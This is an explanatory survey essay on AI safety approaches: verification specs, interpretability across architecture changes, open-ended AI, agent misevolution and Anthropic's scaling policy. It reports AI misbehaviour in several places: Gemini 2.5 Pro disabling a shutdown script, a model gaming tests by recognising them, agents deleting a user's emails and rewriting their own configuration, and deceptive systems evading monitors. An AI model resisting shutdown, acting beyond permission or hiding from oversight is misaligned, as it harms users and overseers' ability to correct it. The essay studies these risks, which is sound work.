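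EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is a world model, but the processor is unusually easy to model because people designed it and wrote down how it should behave.

The project supports the claim by the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, that AI will make verification cheap because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. It also fits ARIA's decision not to fund a specialised proof-finding system. But people want almost every program not to crash, so somebody could specify that property 239 times without thinking much about what each program is for. Some software also has a published standard that can be used as a specification. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's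 version of zlib, a compression library, follows one.

Many requirements are much harder to state. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. For example, a website that shows one customer another customer's bank statement breaks such a rule without crashing. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the right specifications and assumptions. A rule about bank statements is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. "Does not harm anyone" is harder, because it needs a definition of harm and a model of the people who might suffer it.

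AI can also help to write specifications and world models, and the original design depended on this. But the checker gives much less protection for these than for proofs. It will reject a false proof from a dishonest AI system, but it can't detect that the system left the dam out of the world model. People have to notice the omission themselves or trust the AI. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, and says that how much the programme can gain from AI depends partly on how aligned and reliable the models are.

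## Interpretability and the possibility that AI systems change their structure

One way to decide whether to trust an AI system is to look inside it. Interpretability researchers do this with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody set by hand. The most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network. Researchers look for the features it represents, such as a person's name or a mistake in some code, and trace the circuits that combine these features into an answer. They test their explanation by changing one part of the network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

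The usual theory of change for interpretability is that people who understand how a model works can find dangerous tendencies before they affect its behaviour, and then remove or block them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of jailbreaks, which developers now discover by trial and error but might be able to block systematically, all of them, if they could see inside a model. This plan is fairly open about the kind of danger, because someone inspecting a model may find a problem nobody had thought to test for. It is more closed about the technical paradigm, because researchers build their tools for a particular kind of network.

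### Two assumptions about structure

Farr and colleagues (2025), in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a series of posts known as MoSSAIC, attribute two "implicit bets" to mechanistic interpretability:

- the structural properties of networks will stay stable as capabilities grow, with no substantial change of architecture or paradigm;
- people will be able to predict behaviour from those properties reliably enough to make claims about safety.

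Some researchers hope for the stability in the first bet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) proposes studying small, simplified models because the same circuit patterns may appear in models of every size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that interpretability could benefit if architectures keep changing so that fewer parts are active at once. Both papers make these claims tentatively, so the first bet better describes what the work needs than what researchers firmly believe.

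There is some experimental evidence against the second. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed layers from a language model and found that the rest of the network typically restored about 70% of the original output. A layer that contributes 10 points to the right answer might therefore seem to contribute only 3. Researchers who know about this can allow for it, but removing a component is not a simple test of what it does.

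MoSSAIC defines a substrate as the environment in which a system is implemented. For AI, this means the architecture, software and hardware. The definition uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, the computational level is adding numbers, the algorithmic level is the method, such as adding in base 10 rather than binary, and the implementation level is the particular gears. For a language model, the three levels are predicting the next piece of text, an architecture such as the transformer, and the particular chips it runs on. The substrate covers the algorithm and the implementation, and either can change while the task stays the same. A model's weights can be interpreted only in the context of its architecture.

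### From added tools to self-modification

Farr and colleagues describe a series of increasingly radical changes of substrate.

| Scenario | What changes | Why earlier findings might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding shift | Developers give the same model new tools or an external memory | Plans may be stored outside the model, where the old instruments don't look |
| Paradigm shift led by people | Researchers adopt a new architecture or way of learning | The parts that people learned to interpret may no longer exist |
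| Paradigm shift assisted by AI | AI systems help design the new architecture | Changes come faster, and people may not understand the design |
| Self-modification | A system changes its own architecture or gives itself tools | The system may change again before anyone has adapted the instruments |

They also consider deceptive systems, alone or in groups, whose harmful behaviour no longer produces the internal signs that people monitor.

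A 1996 experiment suggests how strange machine-made designs can be. Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit were essential even though they were not connected to the path from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip, so they would have seemed useless to anyone relying on the circuit diagram.

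In a funding request on Manifund, Farr conceded that the arguments were "mostly conceptual at the moment". The first scenario has largely happened, since developers now routinely run models as agents with tools and stored notes. Mamba is the best-studied case of a change in architecture.

### What carried over from transformers to Mamba

Most recent language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a word, a mechanism called attention gives a weight to each earlier word, and researchers can read these weights as a table of which words influenced which. But the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, avoids this by updating a fixed-size summary, called the state, at every step, so it has no table of attention weights for researchers to read.

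Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to calculate one anyway. If *x* is the input at each step, *h* the state and *y* the output, a simplified Mamba layer follows

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t.

*A* sets how much of the old state to keep, *B* how strongly the new input enters and *C* how the layer reads the state. All three can vary with the input. Substituting each state into the next gives the influence of input *j* on a later output *i*:

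α(i, j) = C_i × A_i × A_(i−1) × … × A_(j+1) × B_j.

Suppose the state is a single number, *B* and *C* are always 1, and *A* is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third. The third output is then x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.45x₁, and researchers can read these three coefficients like attention weights. A real Mamba model has roughly a thousand times as many tables of such weights as a transformer, so researchers usually have to average them.

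With these tables, Ali and colleagues could reuse attention rollout, a method that multiplies the tables of successive layers to estimate which inputs affected the answer. They had to rebuild a more refined method, Transformer-Attribution, because Mamba also contains convolutions and extra gates. They tested both methods on image classifiers by checking how well the highlighted pixels matched the pictured object. Rollout labeled 71.0% of pixels correctly for Mamba and 66.8% for a transformer. The rebuilt method scored 74.7% for Mamba, while the original scored 79.3% for the transformer. The results show that the adapted tools were useful and that the more refined one had lost some accuracy, but not which architecture is easier to explain.

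In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried other methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another architecture that keeps a running state.

| Method | Result on the new architectures |
|---|---|
| Tuned lens: read the model's provisional prediction at each layer | Worked much as it does in transformers |
| Probes: train simple classifiers on internal activity | On Mamba, often recovered the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one |
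| Steering vectors: push internal activity towards a behaviour | Worked, but had smaller effects on several behaviours |
| State steering: push the running state instead | A new method, which added slightly to the effect of ordinary steering |

The tuned lens carried over to these architectures because it relies on each layer adding an update to a running total, as layers do in transformers. Listing the features each tool needs is therefore one way to guess which tools will survive the next change. A tool that reads attention weights needs attention or something mathematically similar. A probe needs only internal activity that people can record. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't depend on the architecture, as long as the model still writes its reasoning down.

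The first tools for Mamba appeared within about four months, but detailed understanding has taken longer. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, still call the interpretability of such models "relatively underexplored". They used the hidden attention tables to help locate a bottleneck. Strengthening the signals there improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The improvement is useful, but it is weaker evidence that anyone understands the network. In the original Mamba model, they selected 668 of 768 candidate signals, so the diagnosis was not very precise.

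Mamba therefore supports a mild version of the critique. Most of the methods still worked, and skilled people could adapt the rest. But Mamba is similar to the transformer in its layers and training, so it provides little evidence about a radically different system. A four-month delay is short only if new architectures are rare. If AI systems introduced one every three months, researchers working at that speed would never catch up.

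### When general theory leaves out too much

Farr and colleagues think that agent foundations, the study of what is true of capable agents however people build them, leaves out details that matter in practice. They see this as the opposite of interpretability's mistake, which is to depend on too much detail about particular systems.

They compare it to the way computer scientists classify sorting algorithms. Quicksort (on average) and mergesort both take a number of steps roughly proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items, or about 20 million steps for a million items. But a processor can read data from its small cache around 300 times faster than from main memory, and quicksort often makes better use of the cache. If one program needs main memory for 1% of its steps and another for 5%, the second takes about four times as long, although they have the same classification. Programmers have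 to add the missing details by hand for each machine.

The comparison is fair but incomplete, because general theory can also establish results that hold for every machine, which no study of a particular machine can do. For example, any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items, on any computer. Agent foundations researchers want results of that kind. Leaving out detail is a mistake only when the answer depends on it, and for many questions about AI safety nobody yet knows whether it does.

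### Live theory

MoSSAIC proposes a solution called live theory, which comes from a researcher known as Sahil. Normally, a theorist finds a pattern that many cases share, writes it as a formula with variables, and lets other people fill in the values. In live theory, a researcher writes down an informal insight, called a "theory-prompt", and AI turns it into a different formal theory for each system.

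Farr and colleagues compare this to inviting people to a conference. An organiser can send everyone the same template with a blank for the name, or can tell an AI system the purpose of the invitation and have it write each guest a different letter. The letters may share no wording. Lorenzoni and Werning did something similar by hand in economics, taking the idea that inflation comes from conflict over relative prices and working out its consequences in several different models.

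This approach could suit concepts such as deception, power and harm, which are easier to recognise than to define. For example, a researcher might write that a system is deceptive when it keeps its overseers believing something that its own information contradicts. AI might then turn that description into a probe of a transformer's internal activity, a test of Mamba's running state, or, for an agent with an external memory, a comparison of its notes with its reports. People would still supply the insights, unlike in plans to automate alignment research as a whole.

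Live theory is very open about technical paradigm, since nobody has to know in advance which substrate the insight will be applied to. Its closed assumption is about pace. Farr and colleagues expect a "middle period" in which every researcher has cheap, fast AI that can produce definitions and models as well as proofs. They assume this AI will be moderately creative but will need about as much guidance as a graduate student and won't be able to judge what matters. Sahil thinks people neglect this period because they imagine either that AI will change very little or that superintelligence will make everything unpredictable.

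### The middle period and the mathematics of 2026

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a good test of this assumption. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Mowshowitz reported that the model had been working on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code a computer could check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

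Other results were more remarkable individually. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

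A graduate student who did any of this would be famous. The assumption that AI will be only moderately creative is therefore already wrong for proofs and counterexamples, though it may still be right for judgement. People had already posed most of these problems in terms that mathematicians had defined, whereas live theory needs AI to find good definitions for vague ideas. Baig and colleagues also found that models remain poor at choosing between research proposals. So the middle period may be over for one kind of mathematical work but not for another. Cheap access for everyone is a separate condition, which unreleased models don't meet.

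More creative AI would make the translation step easier, but it would also weaken the reason for having people supply the insights. The translations would be no easier to check, because a definition of "deception" can miss what the researcher meant, just as a specification can in Safeguarded AI.

Researchers could test live theory by repeating the Mamba case with a newly invented architecture, so that the AI could not copy published work. They would give an AI system and a team of people the architecture's code and a short description of the idea behind the tuned lens, then compare how quickly each produced a working version. The experiment would show whether AI can adapt an insight faster than people can, at least when the insight is already fairly precise.

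### Demski's account and readers' doubts

Abram Demski wrote *What, if not agency?* (2025) to explain Sahil's writing, which many people have found hard to follow. Demski describes the essay as somewhere between his own thinking and Sahil's. The wider project, High-Actuation Spaces, takes its name from the idea that people can shape some materials, such as paint and plastic, very freely. AI could make software and mathematics similarly malleable. Sahil would like AI to work less like a robot superhero that fixes everything and more like an exosuit that makes its wearer stronger.

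Demski explains that this vision makes sense only if AI systems don't decide to betray people during the middle period. An AI system that subtly distorted people's concepts while formalising them would defeat the purpose. Sahil expects power-seeking and competent self-protection to appear later than other advanced abilities. This is a closed assumption about the order in which abilities appear, much like the one AI control depends on.

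Sahil mainly argues that living things care about the body they run on, and that software doesn't automatically care about its hardware. For example, if someone copied a person's mind into a computer simulation, the copy would worry about its simulated temperature and ignore the processor's temperature. Demski finds this the least convincing part, because telling the copy about its situation might correct most of the error. One commenter adds that developers could train a system on signals from its own hardware. Another thinks current models tolerate being shut down because they pursue only short-term goals, and that this would change as they took on longer projects.

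Google DeepMind researchers studied a related case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They found that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and that it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. This fits Sahil's view that apparent self-protection in current models may not be significant, but it is no evidence about how long that will remain true. Demski thinks it could remain true for a period of months to decades.

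Other readers doubted that the proposal was useful or couldn't tell what it was. One asked for the best arguments that AI will make it easy to formalise informal ideas, since so much depends on this. Another worried that failures would be harder to trace if everyone had custom-made software. That objection also applies to custom-made theories. If each team uses a different formal definition of deception, a good result from one team may mean little to another.

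### Tools for the models that exist

Another response to possible changes in the structure of AI systems is to expect interpretability results to be less permanent. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had come to think the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that resembles one it expects to face later, and starts with the simplest method that might work.

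Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was happening inside the model, yet more elaborate tools did no better.

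Google DeepMind's approach largely answers the first part of MoSSAIC's critique. The team expects future models to be "qualitatively different", and thinks most detailed findings about today's models matter mainly as evidence about which methods work. It wants research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five years. It also tests its explanations by their effects on behaviour, which makes it less dependent on the second bet.

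Pragmatic interpretability still must assume that success on a proxy task predicts success on later systems. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception. The team recommends looking regularly for such gaps, but people can look only for gaps they can imagine. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* contrasts this approach with the older hope that understanding networks would eventually prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance.

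A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objects that Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change for discoveries they hadn't made yet. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people who think these can substantially reduce the risk should usually prefer them. Popper's argument about future knowledge supports the first commenter up to a point, but it doesn't help a team choose which open-ended project to fund. Google DeepMind's compromise is to let researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task to test what they have found. That may be enough time to notice an odd behaviour in a new model, but it is very little time to develop a theory like Newton's or Darwin's.

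## AI systems built to keep producing novelty

Tools made for today's models are less useful if a system keeps changing after people have studied it. Some researchers want to build what they call open-ended AI, which would never stop inventing new strategies, designs or theories, much as evolution and science do. Open-endedness is a property of a system, whereas an open assumption is a premise in somebody's plan. Still, anyone who expects open-ended systems has a good reason to make open assumptions about what they will produce.

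In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. They expect that training ever larger models on fixed datasets will soon stop being enough. So they make a closed assumption about the technical paradigm but leave open what the systems will discover.

### Novel and learnable

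Their definition involves an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
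- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The made-up prediction errors below fit both conditions. They increase along each row, because someone who stops watching finds later outputs harder to predict, and decrease down each column, because someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting.

| Observer has seen | Error on output 10 | Error on output 20 | Error on output 30 |
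|---|---|---|---|
| 5 outputs | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 outputs | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns that each dot is equally likely to be black or white, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary new patterns, each switch may surprise the observer, but having watched the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so this fails the learnability condition.

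A puzzle generator that picks at random from a fixed list also fails on novelty, since puzzle 1,000 is on average no harder to predict than puzzle 100. A generator that starts with easy puzzles and works up can seem open-ended until it runs out of harder ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

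Scientific research keeps producing new ideas that people can learn to understand. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to anticipate. This is close to Popper's view that nobody can predict future knowledge, although people can understand it when it comes.

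Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find none of them surprising. If a system's work becomes too advanced for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended to them, but it is no less dangerous.

### The case for putting safety first

The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. Under the usual measures of error, a larger error means that the observer gave the output a lower probability. The novelty condition therefore implies that, whenever the observer makes a forecast, some later outputs will look less likely than the ones before them. People can expect an ordinary reinforcement-learning system to do things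 that score well on its fixed reward, but an open-ended system has no fixed objective on which to base such a forecast.

Several other risks follow from this. Guidance that suited an early version may not suit a later one, and a system's goals may change after people have judged it to be aligned. Small differences early in a run can lead to very different results, which makes it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Useful results can take a long time. FunSearch, a program that evolves computer code, needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins. Discoveries might also come faster than institutions can adapt to them, and people's values might shift to fit what the system produces.

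Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two necessarily makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, a popular AI agent whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This suggests that safety work fell behind, but it doesn't show that this was unavoidable.

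An earlier workshop version, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, warned about alignment, predictability and control. The 2026 version adds incidents involving agents that are only partly open-ended. In one, an OpenClaw agent ran short of working memory, dropped an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

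The proposed safeguards would change along with the system. Monitors that use little compute would check every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable overseers, which might themselves be open-ended. Developers would keep updating tests and alignment training, and would red-team the whole process rather than a single finished model. They could also limit the increase in complexity from one output to the next, or keep exploration within a distance ε of behaviour they know to be safe.

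The last proposal depends on which behaviour developers measure from. If they measure from the original safe behaviour, the system always stays within ε of it. If they approve each new behaviour and measure from it instead, 100 steps can take the system up to 100ε from where it began. An evolving overseer has a similar problem, because somebody has to check that it still recognises danger.

### Whether new outputs mean new harms

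The argument from novelty shows that some outputs will be hard to predict, but not that the harm they cause will be hard to predict. AlphaGo surprised the best Go players in the world, but it could only make legal moves on a board, so people could still predict that its moves would be harmless.

Sheth and colleagues try to formalize the danger by defining the risk of a future output as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time *t*. In their formula, a safety certificate fails if this expected harm is within an accepted limit for one output and above it for a later one. Taken literally, that describes a danger the observer already expects at time *t*. The more worrying case is an output that looks safe in advance and turns out not to be, and novelty alone doesn't imply that such outputs will occur. They concede a similar point about alignment, which they say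 needs a separate notion of human values.

Limits from outside the system can make some harms quite predictable. Suppose a robot weighs 2 kilograms and its motors can't move it faster than 1 metre per second. On a flat floor, its kinetic energy is at most ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 joule, whatever new ways of moving it invents, so it can't hit anyone very hard. But it could still knock over a candle and burn the house down, and the speed limit doesn't bound that damage.

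Physical limits on an AI system are much less effective when its output is knowledge. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which enables a dangerous biological agent. Keeping the system out of laboratories wouldn't limit what people could do after reading about the discovery. Their argument is therefore strong for an automated scientist but fairly weak for a robot whose small motors limit the harm it can do.

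The output of an open-ended system may also have regularities. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests looking for them by running a system for a while, making several copies, continuing each with different random choices and seeing how far they diverge. If all the copies end up with similar abilities, developers can predict something about the next run even if they can't predict its details. Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated the wildlife and did not control the pest.

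### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, ask instead how an AI system could cope with a world that keeps producing novelty. They think the mathematics of machine learning has drawn attention away from this question. They call the problem Knightian uncertainty, but they mainly mean unawareness, because they are concerned with situations nobody has thought of.

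Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard formalism, the Markov decision process, specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent may have to discover the probabilities and rewards by trial and error, but they are already fixed when it starts, and the usual assumption is that it will later work in the same world. Like realizability, this leaves no room for a world outside the model.

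The discount γ also gives distant events almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points a thousand steps from now counts as about 0.04 points today, so the agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 0.05 points.

Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, for example by training an agent on varied environments or giving it a range of possible probabilities. Lehman and colleagues reply that a person still has to choose what varies. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. The agent will treat a new species as safe if its cap measurements are typical of edible ones, though a sensible forager would leave an unknown mushroom alone. Optimising for the expected world can even make things worse when something unexpected happens. An airline that carries exactly enough fuel for each planned route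 saves money, but a plane that has to divert may run out.

Evolution makes no forecasts at all. Lehman and colleagues attribute its robustness to four things:

- lineages that can't persist die out, however long that takes;
- new kinds of organism keep appearing, each in effect a different bet on the future;
- each adaptation creates new problems for other species, which tests their bets;
- any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

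Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. They had not adapted to those lakes specifically, but they spread rapidly and clogged water pipes.

Diversity explains much of this success. If 20 lineages each have an independent 10% chance of surviving some unforeseen disaster, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average, though, 18 of the 20 die out. The mussels are also a selected example, since species that fail in a new lake don't become well known. Evolution is robust because it continues even when most lineages die out, but people can't treat their own civilisation as expendable. Evolution also selects for persistence, which is a worrying trait in an AI system that somebody may need to shut down.

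Lehman and colleagues would keep machine learning rather than replace it with evolution. They suggest training many different policies and discarding those that fail on unusual tests, or having language models invent new kinds of situations for agents to face. Competing language models could also train on data in the order people produced it, so that each new period tests what they learned from earlier ones. More ambitiously, Lehman and colleagues want simulated worlds where creatures keep evolving. They also want new mathematics for unforeseen events, though they acknowledge that this may be impossible.

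### The reply from large models

The obvious objection is that large pretrained models already handle tasks nobody trained them for. Lehman and colleagues accept that broad data and large networks capture a surprising amount of useful behaviour. But in January 2025 they argued that models were still fragile, citing invented references, jailbreaks and unreliable agents, while acknowledging that these failures were changing over time.

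The models that solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026 can't have learned the solutions from their training data, because nobody had found them. This is strong evidence that such systems can do more than recombine solutions they have seen.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how an AI would handle the forager's mushroom. A mathematical problem may be extremely hard, but its rules don't change while someone is working on it, and a proof checker can reject a bad answer. The forager has to notice that the usual rule may not apply, with no checker and perhaps only one attempt. Leading models have failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees, but those tasks were fairly ordinary, so novelty may not have been the difficulty. A better test would give agents long, familiar jobs, change something important without telling them, and count how often they stop to ask.

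### After certification

A certificate describes a system as it was when tested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly it can go out of date. They had a coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code work on ordinary software problems for three rounds, writing down strategies to use later. With those notes available, the agent refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed, and nobody had tried to corrupt the agent.

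If the fall was even, the agent lost about 15 percentage points per round. For a developer who required at least 95%, even testing after every round would have been too late, because the agent would have fallen below the limit after the first. Treating each batch of notes as a new version and testing it before the agent uses it would be safer. But Shao and colleagues could measure this decline because somebody had already written a test for harmful code. Continuous testing catches known problems sooner, but to catch unknown ones, developers also need people or AI monitors to look for odd behaviour in general, such as an agent editing its own instructions at night.

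Diversity protects against failures that would affect every copy of a system at once. Lehman and colleagues give the example of hundreds of self-driving cars that meet the same rare weather and all fail on the same day. Using several different systems helps when only one of them needs to keep working, for example to keep a hospital running, but it raises the risk when a single failure would be a catastrophe, such as an AI takeover. If five independent systems each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single system.

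Limits on irreversible action depend least on predicting what will go wrong. An email service could hold everything an agent deletes for 30 days, and enforce this outside the agent so that the hold would still work if the agent forgot its instructions. The user could then recover from the OpenClaw incident, and from deletions with causes nobody has thought of. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a related research problem called selective discovery, in which a system must find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. In a simple version, a robot must learn as many new behaviours as possible without ever hitting a wall.

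Limiting irreversible action is much harder when the system's product is information. No one can take back a recipe for a pathogen once it has been published. Developers would have to review discoveries before releasing them, and the reviewers would need to recognise dangers as new as the discoveries themselves.

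## If-then commitments and capability thresholds

A developer that has to review dangerous discoveries before releasing them must first decide which models need that much care. Many AI companies do this through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if an AI system reaches a stated capability threshold. Because these promises depend on what a model can do, developers don't have to forecast when a danger will arrive, but they still need to start early on safeguards that take years to build.

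A commitment about biological weapons might work like this:

1. The developer describes a threat. Here, someone with a basic scientific education uses a model's help to make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, such as help that makes this person significantly more likely to succeed.
3. Its staff test each new model, starting with quick questions about biology. If the model does well, they may run a slower trial in which some volunteers have the model's help with harmless laboratory tasks and others don't.
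4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that makes the model's weights hard to steal.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model or stops training until they are.

For an if-then commitment to work, people have to name the dangerous capability before a model has it, have a test that will detect it in time, and know in advance which safeguard will be sufficient. These are closed assumptions about technology. People also have to be right that the developer will stop if the safeguard is missing, which is a closed assumption about institutions. If nobody has named a danger, a model can become dangerous in that way without crossing any threshold.

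### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund at the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what safeguards more capable models would need. It promised to pause training or delay new models whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them.

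Anthropic (2026) described the policy's original theory of change when it announced version 3.0. The policy would force the company to treat safeguards as requirements, and competitors would copy it. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protection that no single company could provide.

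The main changes are below in chronological order, taken mostly from the version history on the policy's web page, where Anthropic (2026) explains each update.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set out the ASLs and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and widened an exception for reckless competitors |
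| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews and revised the threshold for new weapons |

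Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

The first version also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale could take a model past a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption when it plans for the next several increases in scale.

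### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both lists from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
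| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that they won't do it |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers hostile states, the company's own insiders and the AI systems themselves |

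Anthropic plans to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its commitments fall furthest short of the recommendations in the last row, where the recommended standard would probably require security good enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic promises only research towards such security.

The policy also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them: it had launched its security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports also cover some models that only its staff use. Outside experts must review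 a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge its conclusions.

Anthropic still makes one conditional promise to stop. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Requiring a clear lead makes this promise much easier to keep than the original one, since a company that is ahead loses less by waiting.

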